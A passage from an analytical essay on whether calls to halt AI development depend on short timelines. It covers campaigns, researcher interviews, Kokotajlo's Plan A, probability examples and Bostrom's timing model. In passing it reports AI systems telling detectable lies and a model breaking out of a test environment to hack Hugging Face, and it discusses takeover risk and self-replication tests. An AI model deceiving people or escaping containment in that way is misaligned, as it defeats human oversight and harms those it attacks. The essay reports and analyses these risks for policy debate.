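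Supporters and critics disagreed about how much the statement would stop. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Dean Ball, a policy writer, called it counterproductive and silly. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that he could not see how AI research could proceed if superintelligence were forbidden until proven safe. He also feared that enforcement would require a global body with unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to regulate.

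The next table sets the four campaigns' demands side by side.

| Campaign | Before August 2025 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause on training the most powerful general AI, through a fast global treaty | A pause on advanced general-purpose AI, through a binding treaty |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on AGI | A permanent ban on AGI |
| ControlAI | In Britain, probably binding regulation | Binding regulation in Britain, and a ban on superintelligence elsewhere |
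| Future of Life Institute | In 2023, at least six months without training beyond GPT-4 | A ban on superintelligence until both conditions hold |

### Longer timelines or a wider coalition?

There is some evidence that longer timelines influenced the institute's new demand. The institute published the statement eleven weeks after GPT-5's release, while many people believed AI had stalled. It wrote in the introduction that companies aimed to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", which sounds much less urgent than Tegmark's two years.

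A ban on superintelligence is also easier to defend when AGI looks distant. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* points out that the ban's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during that time. Krishnan opposed the statement as a call to "Stop AI", although he had said that AGI was not imminent.

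The wording about dates is weaker evidence of a shift than it looks. Tegmark was talking about an AI that people might lose control over, while the institute was describing the companies' plans for superintelligence, a later milestone. The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said that leading experts expected superintelligence in less than ten years, which could still mean two. (The institute's website dates the release five months after the launch.) The Marketing AI Institute reported that the organisers had warned of superintelligence in as little as one or two years. If that second-hand account is right, Tegmark's institute had not moved its dates later.

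The case for a wider coalition is stronger. Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, agree on little else, and the signatories also included evangelical leaders, Nobel laureates and actors. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, wrote in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that they were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute wrote that it wanted to publicise the growing opposition to a rush to superintelligence. A short text that many people could accept served that purpose better than a detailed policy.

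Some signatories wanted the ban to cover AGI too. One argued in a comment on *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that a company with AGI could reach superintelligence by adding hardware. Another commenter wanted the same thing but doubted that enough people would agree to it yet. Soares signed although he would have worded the statement differently. Two months after moving his own AGI forecast later, Kokotajlo signed because he thought the statement was basically common sense.

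The institute had reasons to abandon the old wording besides building a coalition. Opponents had for years used the 2023 letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI. Companies had also released many models better than GPT-4, so a demand to stop at that level would have meant undoing finished work. In February, PauseAI had removed GPT-4 from its headline, and MIRI was already asking for a ban on superintelligence.

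Hardin's release relied heavily on public opinion. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, some of whom may have had no opinion, so 64% is the better measure of support.

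The coalition explanation therefore fits the evidence better. GPT-5's reception may have made a narrower demand more attractive, but the institute did not connect the two, and the demand had other causes that predated August.

### GPT-5, the bubble and the forecasts of 2026

Neither the statement nor Hardin's release mentions GPT-5, a possible AI investment bubble or the revisions to *AI 2027*. In its September proposal, Stop AI still used o3 as its example of recent progress. The groups left the slowdown narrative out of some of their main public appeals, though they may have responded to it in interviews or on social media, where campaigners also make their case.

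Campaigners could also keep people's attention by pointing to the harm chatbots were already causing. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* reported in August 2025 that groups focused on extinction had begun new work on automation, privacy and deepfakes. The Future of Life Institute went further in 2026. Hardin's page lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human, a statement of "pro-human" principles and a partnership with Florida to protect families from dangerous AI companion apps. These causes do not depend on when AGI arrives, but the institute had worked on present-day harms before, so the new work is at most a change of emphasis.

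When forecasts shortened again in 2026, some news coverage went back to giving near dates. In July, Fortune (2026) introduced ControlAI's British campaign by saying that AGI could be as little as three years away, but ControlAI's own statement gives no date. Da Rui and Fournes treated short timelines mainly as a problem for a movement that needs time to grow. Lifland and his colleagues tied the case for a pause to near dates much more directly in their November update.

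The demand for a ban on superintelligence had not replaced the demand for a pause, and that September US Senator Bernie Sanders put both into one bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that he announced it on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might qualify as AGI. The bill's summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

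Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, so their ban could apply much sooner than the Future of Life Institute's. Sanders justified the ban by saying that company leaders had admitted they were losing control of their technology.

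## What did researchers say when their own timelines grew longer?

The campaigns mostly left the longer forecasts out of their main appeals, but the journalist Garrison Lovely asked researchers about them directly. Lovely had argued in August 2025 that AI progress was not grinding to a halt, and that December he published a set of interviews in MIT Technology Review. He had spoken to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio and Toner, to find out whether the previous six months had changed their minds.

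Most of the researchers interviewed said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year, Lovely wrote in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete's introduction to the interviews. They still generally favoured stronger regulation. They saw the talk of an AI bubble as a minor setback and the disappointment over GPT-5 as more distracting than informative.

Lovely noticed two nearly contradictory feelings among the researchers, who were glad to have more time but frustrated that people in power were pushing policy against them. The feelings are compatible, because extra years only help if someone uses them. A researcher who hopes to use those years to work on safety rules has good reason to worry when the White House treats slower progress as grounds for fewer rules.

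### How much the interviews can show

The interviews are better evidence about prominent safety researchers than about halt advocates. The magazine wanted some of the movement's biggest names, and few of the people it quoted make a halt their main demand. Lovely couldn't include everyone's views, and the published interviews are edited and condensed.

The researchers' comments appeared in a package of articles called Hype Correction. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Hype Correction*, the magazine used the phrase to mean a reset of expectations about AI. When public figures are asked whether recent setbacks have shaken them, they have an incentive to say no. The researchers' admission that their timelines had grown longer is more informative than their claim to be undeterred, because critics could use the admission against them.

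### Five researchers and their policies

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, said his median forecast for fully automated AI research and development had moved from three years away to five or six. The change was about as large as Kokotajlo's between April 2025 and January 2026. "Thank God we have more time," Ladish told Lovely. His comment does not show whether he wanted a halt before or after his forecast changed.

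Bengio saw less need to revise his views because he thought GPT-5 was on trend. METR's measurements support that judgment fairly well, at least over the longer record. A halt was not his main demand, and GPT-5's performance gave him no reason to change his position.

Toner told Lovely that people in AI had long expected AGI to be many decades away, and that most predictions now ranged from the next few years to 20 years. An extra year or two is small compared with that change. She said that AGI would be a huge deal if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years, and that a lot of people should be working on it. This is an argument for more research and preparation, but it doesn't require development to stop.

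Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Two months earlier he had signed the Statement on Superintelligence on the understanding that it only required adequate safety measures. He therefore thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe, whenever those systems arrive. His remark describes the wider movement less accurately, because Tegmark and Stop AI had both warned in 2025 that the danger might be close.

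David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, comes closest to being a halt advocate. He told Lovely that international coordination might take decades, so a few more years would not be nearly enough. He founded a nonprofit called Evitable to end what he calls the reckless race to superintelligence. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, he wants international limits on what AI can do, enforced mainly by the American and Chinese governments. He has suggested that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips. Companies could keep using their existing chips but could no longer add computing power every year, as forecasts of rapid progress assume they will.

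Krueger had also helped set up a British government institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, but he has since dismissed many of the methods in use as inadequate. He sounded no calmer in January 2026, a month after Lovely's article, when researchers asked a group of experts how people could become more resilient to the changes AI will bring. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, answered that all other efforts at resilience would be meaningless if humanity went extinct.

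### Kokotajlo in 2025

Kokotajlo is the easiest of these researchers to follow over time, because he gave long interviews before and after GPT-5. In May 2025, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that 2028 now looked more likely than 2027 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). He called this "really good news" and said he felt quite optimistic about it, although the subject still gave him nightmares. He was therefore welcoming later dates three months before the slowdown narrative emerged.

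He did not ask Douthat's audience to support a halt. He said the future described in *AI 2027* would be quite bad for humanity, but his main political proposal was democratic control of superintelligence. He compared superintelligence to the American army, which could seize power but has to work within checks and balances. He thought ordinary people, or at least Congress, should likewise be able to see what the most powerful AI systems are doing and help decide their goals.

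Kokotajlo was glad that AI systems were already telling detectable lies, because companies had a couple of years to find a lasting fix. He wished they had longer, but added, "that's the name of the game". In July he discussed the need for transparency in AI development, which the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* (2025) calls critical.

By September he was asking for much more. He spoke to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, on 9 September, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He wanted regulation in each country and international deals to apply similar rules everywhere. In the near term, he wanted companies to tell the public what their unreleased models could do and what warning signs they had seen, and he wanted more money for hardware that could verify compliance with an international deal.

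His interest in verification came partly from war games. His team had asked players to act as the American president, the Chinese leadership, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. The players representing governments often wanted a deal, but each side feared that the other would agree to it and then run a secret data centre. Kokotajlo thought inspectors could overcome this distrust in stages:

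1. They would track the location of a very large majority of AI chips, so that any hidden data centre would be comparatively small.
2. They would check whether the chips were on or off.
3. With better devices, they could tell whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.
4. With better devices still, they could do this without exposing state secrets.

He thought the first two stages were relatively easy and the other two needed more research. Without such devices, the two countries would have to shut down each other's data centres and send people to confirm that the chips were cold.

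Kokotajlo also rejected the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* as a plan. In that ending, an American company slows down for a few months, uses its lead over China to do safety research, solves alignment and then starts racing again. He said humanity gets lucky in this scenario, and he called it an "incredibly terrifying path".

He called GPT-5 a "very small update" to his forecast, because the model was on trend. Before the launch, it had been reasonable to think that ability might jump suddenly, and this became slightly less likely when no jump came. METR's trial of AI coding tools mattered more to him. The developers in the trial had thought that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and he took this as a sign that enthusiastic employees of AI companies were probably making the same mistake. He described this as a huge relief, because if tools that could handle one-hour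 tasks were already speeding up research, tools that could handle month-long tasks would presumably speed it up far more.

He said his team was writing a new scenario that would recommend a course of action, because many readers had found *AI 2027* depressing and asked for something positive to work towards. He planned to set it around 2030 because his timelines had grown, but he did not present the longer forecast as a reason for seeking international deals.

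In October he signed the Statement on Superintelligence. By December, his forecast had moved later again. He likened the change to a better prognosis in a situation that was "still basically the same". But he told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and called the posts in which Sacks and Krishnan had dismissed the warnings "deranged and/or dishonest".

The comparison with a prognosis is apt, though it does not show that longer timelines are irrelevant to policy. A patient who learns that they have five years instead of two still has the disease, but may have time for a slower treatment that works better. Hardware verification is like that slower treatment because engineers would have to design the devices and companies would have to install them.

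### The plan he published in 2026

Kokotajlo's team published its recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal. Kokotajlo explained the plan later that month in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Under it, the United States and China would ban using AI to accelerate AI research explosively and make companies publish their research on frontier models. Publication would let other companies and countries catch up, so no single company or government could control all the most powerful systems.

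Computing power would keep growing during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would restart faster than before. To prevent this, the two countries would also make their new data centres easy for each other to destroy. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where each country could disable the other's machines without attacking the other's territory.

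Plan A contains two pauses. In the first, companies stop new training runs while governments set up verification, which Kokotajlo thought might take six to eighteen months. The second comes in the 2030s, when development stops at about the level of top human experts until researchers solve alignment, however long that takes. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research and quoted Kokotajlo saying his team were "not exactly de-growthers".

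The second pause is a halt in the ordinary sense, which would last until it was safe to continue. But Plan A allows AI to become much more capable first, and Kokotajlo explicitly preferred it to what he called Plan S, which would shut down all AI development now. His main objection to Plan S was that the shutdown would probably not last, and AI would then advance at full speed. He also worried that a secret project could overtake countries that were making no progress, and that people would lose the benefits of AI. He thought supporters of a shutdown would call him too pessimistic about international cooperation, and he said he might switch to their plan if it proved more feasible and stable.

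Kokotajlo described the central idea of Plan A the September before it came out, when his timelines were lengthening. By the time it was published, amid the faster progress of 2026, his timelines had shortened again. This may have made him more insistent, but he already supported an international slowdown when his timelines were growing longer.

### The fear of lost credibility

Some of the researchers Lovely interviewed worried that early dates could damage public trust. Toner described a "boy-who-cried-wolf" problem, in which people who hear a warning too early ignore it later, when it matters. Krueger expected that if 2027 turned out to be an ordinary year, many people would think the whole concern had been refuted. Both thought this could happen even if most researchers had never predicted AGI by 2027, because the public would remember the most dramatic date.

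Kokotajlo replied that critics misstated how confident he had been. El Louadi (2025) did so the same month in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, writing that both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book assert that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. But in September Kokotajlo had given a 25% to 30% chance of a good outcome, which left at most about a 75% chance of a bad one, regardless of date. He had also given a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would take much longer than ten years.

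El Louadi was closer to Kokotajlo's view on obsolescence. Kokotajlo expected most people to stop working even if everything went well, and he thought AGI was 80% to 90% likely within about ten years. That is a confident prediction but short of near certainty, and few readers will remember the difference. The title of *AI 2027* made the misunderstanding more likely.

Some commentators drew the conclusion that Toner and Krueger feared. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* pointed out that companies had released models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, some with very limited safety training, and that no worldwide wave of hacking had followed. It concluded that people were leaving existential anxiety behind. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expected a catastrophe at that level of computing power, but it applies much less to researchers who expect the greatest danger after AI has automated its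 own development.

### Did the damage happen?

American policy on AI was mixed in late 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI, after Congress had refused to ban such laws for ten years, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. But Trump had begun removing barriers to AI development in January, and the Senate rejected that ban in July, a month before GPT-5 launched, so the administration's hostility to regulation and Congress's resistance to the ban both predate the launch.

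California is a clearer test, because its legislature passed SB 53 in September, when talk of an AI slowdown was at its peak. Lovely called the bill the first major American AI safety law. It falls far short of halting AI development, but GPT-5's reception evidently did not stop a large state from acting on the risks of frontier AI.

The public did not lose interest in those risks either. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute in October wanted superintelligence held back, although one poll cannot show whether support had changed since the summer. In December, *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) highlighted a Time report that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders were increasingly urging caution about AI, partly because of its effects on families. The following June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote of "growing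 public disquiet" over consequences such as unemployment.

People who fear for their jobs or families may support limits on AI without believing that it could cause human extinction, so these signs of concern do not show that the public still trusted the researchers' most serious warnings. Hinton thought those warnings were gaining credibility among powerful people. He told Lovely that the biggest recent change was that people who were hard to dismiss now shared them. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had gone with him to explain the danger to the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai.

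By July 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration had just come around to the idea of AI safety, though Congress was still gridlocked. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two before, while alignment was going somewhat worse. He was encouraged that the administration was willing to confront AI companies and that several members of Congress were talking about losing control of AI.

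Any harm GPT-5 did to the movement's influence in Washington therefore seems to have been temporary. This does not prove that Toner's fear was mistaken, because AI models had since improved quickly, and that same month an OpenAI model had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Officials may have listened because of what they could now see for themselves, not because they still trusted the people who had predicted it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) continued to praise Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster, but its author had helped write *AI 2027*.

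Gary Marcus faulted the movement because people had taken its warnings too seriously, whereas Toner worried that they would stop listening. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argued that belief in a forecast he considered wrong had given AI companies far more power than their products deserved. He thought the government had eventually believed the predictions too, and had tried to seize the technology. He still wanted society to work much harder on AI safety, and wrote that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time.

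Krueger's prediction about how people will react to an ordinary 2027 cannot be tested until that year is over.

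## Does the case for a halt depend on short timelines?

If 2027 turns out to be an ordinary year, some arguments for a halt will weaken and others will hardly change. Stuart Russell's remark that the case for AI safety isn't about imminence is true of only some of these arguments.

The in-time argument compares T, the number of years until superintelligence, with A, the number of years alignment will take. Anyone campaigning for a halt also has to consider C, the number of years governments need to agree on one and enforce it.

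### A worked example

The probability that alignment is ready in time is P(A ≤ T), so a two-year delay helps only if A might fall within those two years. Similarly, the probability that a halt is in force in time is P(C ≤ T).

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from mid-2028 to about mid-2030 during 2025. For simplicity, this example assumes that superintelligence arrives on exactly those dates. Counting from April 2025, T rises from 3.2 to 5.2 years. The ranges for A and C in this table are invented, and every value within a range is equally likely.

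| Invented assumption | Chance if T is 3.2 years | Chance if T is 5.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment needs 0 to 10 years, and is ready in time | 32% | 52% |
| Alignment needs 20 to 60 years, and is ready in time | 0% | 0% |
| A halt needs 2 to 12 years, and is in force in time | 12% | 32% |

An optimist here is someone who believes the first row, and a pessimist is someone who believes the second. Because of the later date, the optimist now thinks alignment will probably be ready, while the pessimist's view of alignment has not changed. Both should think a halt has become easier to achieve.

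A campaign for a halt makes the difference only if governments act in time and alignment researchers don't finish in time. If A and C are independent, the optimist puts the chance of this at 0.68 × 0.12, or about 8%, with the earlier date, and 0.48 × 0.32, or about 15%, with the later one. For the optimist, the later date therefore makes a halt less likely to be needed but the campaign nearly twice as likely to matter. The chance that it matters peaks at 16% when T is six years, then falls to zero at ten years, when alignment is certain to be ready.

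For the pessimist, the chance that the campaign matters rises from 12% to 32%. It reaches 100% when T is twelve years and starts to fall only after T passes twenty.

The two would also want halts of very different lengths. If a halt begins after five years and research continues at the same pace, the optimist needs it to last at most five years, while the pessimist needs between 15 and 55.

Shorter timelines make a halt more urgent but also harder to achieve. If superintelligence were due at the end of 2027, T would be 2.7 years and the chance of a halt in time would be only 7%.

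### What a single date leaves out

The example treats T as a known number, but a forecast is a spread of possible dates. Another invented forecast might give a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives in two years, a 20% chance that it takes four, and a 40% chance that it takes ten, which makes the median four years. If the forecaster changes the middle figure from four years to six, the median also becomes six.

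But the optimist's chance of having alignment ready rises only from 56% to 60%, and the chance of a halt in time only from 36% to 40%. There is still a 40% chance of superintelligence in two years, before any halt could be in force. An advocate learns little from a later median unless the early dates have also become less likely.

T, A and C also affect one another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, more people and money go into safety, and researchers understand the problem better. Progress after automation is also likely to be slower, which gives people more time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. The chance of avoiding an AI takeover should therefore be higher in the later worlds, even without a halt.

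The note also gives a reason why longer timelines might make alignment harder. Today's models gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing. If superintelligence takes longer, developers are more likely to reach it by some other method, perhaps one that starts from something more like a strategy game. Alignment research on today's models might then be less useful.

C could also move in either direction. Officials who hear a later date may feel less pressure to negotiate, but there is also more time for accidents that frighten them. Forethought expects China to be more likely to make its own advanced chips by 2035. That would probably make a halt harder to enforce, because a treaty like MIRI's depends on tracking chips, which is easier while only a few companies can make them.

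### Four arguments for a halt

People who want a halt give at least four separate reasons, and longer timelines affect each one differently.

| Reason for a halt | If superintelligence comes two years later | If it comes thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is a few years behind | Much weaker | Probably gone |
| Alignment is decades away, or impossible with present methods | Almost the same | Weaker, unless alignment is impossible |
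| Nobody can date the arrival, so governments should act now | The same, if early dates remain likely | Weaker, if early dates become unlikely |
| Governments need many years to arrange a halt | A halt is more achievable, but still urgent | Governments could start later |

Longer timelines should most change the minds of people who think alignment research is only a few years behind. The Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause made most sense on this view, because a short delay could be enough for the research to catch up. Someone who thinks safety research is two years behind, and then learns that it has two extra years, needs a new reason to ask for a halt.

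MIRI believes that the gap is decades long. Its staff member Rob Bensinger accepted in 2025 that slower progress would help, but only in the way that having ten years instead of one would help alchemists turn lead into gold. He thinks the field is still trading interesting philosophical ideas and has little of the technical understanding it needs. If he is right, a two-year change in a forecast hardly affects the case for a halt.

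This argument depends heavily on A, which could be much smaller if AI systems can do alignment research themselves. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, expected humans and AI below superhuman level to make almost no progress on alignment during a race to superintelligence. He thought that an AI too weak to notice its own misaligned preferences was probably also too weak to do the research well. This worry is plausible, but it is a judgement about systems nobody has built. Someone who rejects it could accept all of MIRI's dates and still not want a halt lasting decades.

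The argument from uncertainty, which Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Szilard's letter, remains strong when forecasts move back and forth, but only while superintelligence is still reasonably likely to arrive early. A 10% chance of superintelligence within five years might justify a precaution that requires large sacrifices, when a 0.1% chance would not. Elmore's advice to choose a plan that works on any timeline has the same limit, since a halt requires sacrifices every year it lasts.

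Longer timelines help only the argument from slow diplomacy. Krueger thinks international coordination might take decades. A participant in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI said that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that nuclear arms talks take years to start and then another three or four to produce a treaty. With the invented range of 2 to 12 years for C, governments would need an 11-year head start for a 90% chance of being in time. For superintelligence in mid-2030, they should have started in mid-2019.

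The same participant expected governments to move faster if the danger became obvious, as they did with Covid vaccines. If that is right, C would shrink in a crisis, and waiting would do less harm than the example suggests.

### The case for waiting

Some people who take the danger seriously think a halt now would come too early. In the 2023 debate, a safety researcher proposed a conditional pause instead. Governments would pass the law straight away, but developers would have to stop only when a model failed a test. For example, the pause might begin when a model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and operate without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue after showing that the model would not cause the harm in question.

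The researcher had several reasons for preferring this to a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause. The evidence of danger would be clearer, so the public would probably support a longer pause. More people would agree to the rule, because it would not make anyone give up something they were already doing. An early pause would also risk a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended, since computing power and better algorithms might build up in the meantime.

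A conditional pause has another advantage when forecasts are unreliable. If progress slows, models fail the test later, so the pause starts later and no one has to predict a date. An immediate halt has the same drawbacks whether superintelligence is three or thirty years away.

Another participant replied that nobody could write a clear test for how much danger is too much, because nobody understands how new abilities arise. He wanted a ban on very large models until governments had a regulator able to judge them. The researcher said he also wanted to push for legislation immediately, but they disagreed about what companies should be allowed to build in the meantime.

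A 2026 forum essay made the argument again, criticising people who wanted a pause "at some point, but not yet". Its author argued that governments cannot stop an industry at the exact moment they choose, and that by the time everyone is confident a model is dangerous, it may be too late to begin. A first pause would also make the next one easier, because governments would already have the machinery for it and the public would have seen that a pause was possible.

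One reader answered with the example of Covid. Governments gained experience from the first lockdowns, but opponents also had time to organise, so a second set of restrictions might be harder to impose. Another reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. If a pause began and no danger was visible, opponents could say it had achieved nothing.

Neither side has a close precedent, but a conditional pause works only if governments have enough time to act between the failed test and the disaster. Suppose a model fails the test when, at the usual pace of progress, disaster is twelve months away. If progress then speeds up by a factor of 1.9, as METR measured at Anthropic, governments have a little over six months. They could hardly negotiate a treaty, find the chips and train inspectors in that time. People who want to wait therefore already have good reason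 to support much of what MIRI calls an off switch.

### The cost of delay

A halt also delays whatever good superintelligence might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas others have compared it to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, though superintelligence could not have saved them all.

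His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would have about 1,400. Building it immediately raises their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer, so he then asks how long people should wait. In his next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research progresses. The best waiting time is

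t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if someone launches superintelligence today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the number inside the square brackets is 1 or less, there is no reason to wait. The formula gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
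|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 26 years | Wait 15 years | Wait 4.7 years |

If safety research is very slow, it can be better to launch immediately, because people die during the wait and the delay adds little safety. But if the risk is extremely high and safety research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

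These waits start today, so they include the years before anyone can build superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. If superintelligence becomes possible in 3.2 years, that leaves 6.2 years of deliberate delay, compared with 4.2 years if it becomes possible in 5.2. The longer timeline therefore shortens the halt needed by about a third. If the risk is 90% and falls by 1% a year, the same change in timeline shortens the deliberate delay only from about 23 years to 21.

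Someone as pessimistic as MIRI could therefore use a formula designed to account for the harm of delay and still conclude that the world needs a two-decade halt. But MIRI would not accept launching after 26 years, when the risk would still be about 69%. Under the formula, launching is the better choice at that point because most people alive today would otherwise die of something else.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once researchers have a system capable of AGI, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. A pause achieves the most once such a system exists, and he finds the best length is often months or a few years. In many of his scenarios, it is also best to reach that point sooner than companies would by default. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under these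 assumptions, longer timelines can be a reason to speed up.

He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary pause might become permanent. Two other failures on his list become more likely when timelines are long. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one, or advocates may lose credibility because they asked for a pause and no catastrophe followed.

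In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objected that this analysis leaves out most of what people care about. It counts the remaining years of people alive today and ignores everyone who might live later. He doubted that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wanted consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

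*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately leaves out future people. In a preface to the forum version, the author wrote that he had left the question of how to minimise existential risk for later, and that other important factors would affect the best timeline overall. He has since told critics that he would not endorse this narrow view as the whole truth, though it might be one part of a sound position. Haggstrom thought this let him avoid responsibility for a conclusion that powerful people might use.

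Another critic argued that if doctors learned to slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom accepts that this could justify launching as much as 50 years from now, and that such a discovery is more plausible if AGI is decades away. His work identifies a serious harm that halt advocates need to address, but the size of that harm depends on how likely the discovery is, which he does not estimate.

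### MacAskill's dispute with MIRI

Few of the arguments between the philosopher Will MacAskill and Bensinger in 2025 were about dates. In a review on X of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, MacAskill wrote that a global ban was extremely unlikely, distracted from practical work on safety and regulation, and could do harm if governments implemented it badly. For example, if only the leading companies stopped, others could catch up, and more companies would be racing when development resumed.

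Bensinger took this to mean that governments should let the race continue. He replied that MacAskill's hopes depended on several doubtful assumptions, including that progress would be steady and that AI systems would help align their successors. He argued that if those assumptions had even a 10% chance of failing, people should reject the plan, just as they would stop their families from boarding an aeroplane with the same chance of crashing.

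MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He supported monitoring computing power and wanted society to use many measures at once, including ways to slow the stage when AI rapidly improves itself. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, although he thought estimates up to 40% fitted the same general view. He rejected the claim that only a global moratorium would make a real difference. He asked how anyone could be so sure that present safety work would not reduce the risk at all, even if it was not enough.

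This is a good objection to the book's confidence, but a weaker one to a halt as a precaution. MacAskill said he knew of nobody who believed both that the risk was 10% and that a moratorium was the only way to reduce it. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 comes fairly close to that position. It argues mostly from a 10% chance of extinction, though MIRI's leaders think the true figure is far higher.

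MacAskill leaned slightly towards speeding AI up at that point, though he said he often changed his mind. He reasoned that if AI began to improve itself earlier, it would have fewer chips to use, so the process might be slower, and society would notice the danger sooner. But he thought that how this stage happened and how people governed it mattered much more than when it happened. A commenter who shared MIRI's worry replied that nobody was governing it, and that alignment would not be ready if self-improvement came soon.

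The two sides agreed more about keeping a halt possible. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who defended MacAskill's review, thought MIRI's proposed ban was a poor policy but said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down in future. Bensinger replied that if everyone agreed on this, they should first discuss how to get that option. A longer timeline would give them more time to create it, and neither would have to change his estimate of the risk.

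### Could any evidence change the demand?

If advocates demand a halt whatever the timeline forecast, a sceptic may reasonably wonder whether anything would persuade them that they were wrong.

A missed date cannot directly refute the demand for a halt, because a demand is not a prediction. But its supporters should be able to name some evidence that would change their minds. In the worked example, a T of ten years is enough to change the optimist's mind, while the pessimist would need a T of several decades or a breakthrough in alignment.

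Advocates differ in how well they meet this test. MIRI's draft agreement sets demanding conditions for lifting the ban, but researchers could in principle satisfy most of them. No research result could change Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban. The Future of Life Institute's requirement of public support is a different kind of condition, because it concerns who has the right to decide.

People who want to wait face the same question. Bensinger complained that they keep hoping AI will transform alignment research next year, and asked what result would convince them that this approach was not working. He also asked how early that result would come and how much time it would leave governments to act. A conditional pause with a published test at least partly answers these questions.

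### A policy that does depend on dates

The case for American controls on chip exports to China is a clear example of one that depends on timelines. After Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, some critics called the decision obviously foolish. A commenter on a weekly AI newsletter replied that it made sense for anyone who did not expect AGI soon. If the critical year is 2027, keeping chips from China limits what its companies can build in time. If it is 2035, the chips China bought in 2025 will no longer matter, but its ability to make its own will. Export controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop that ability.

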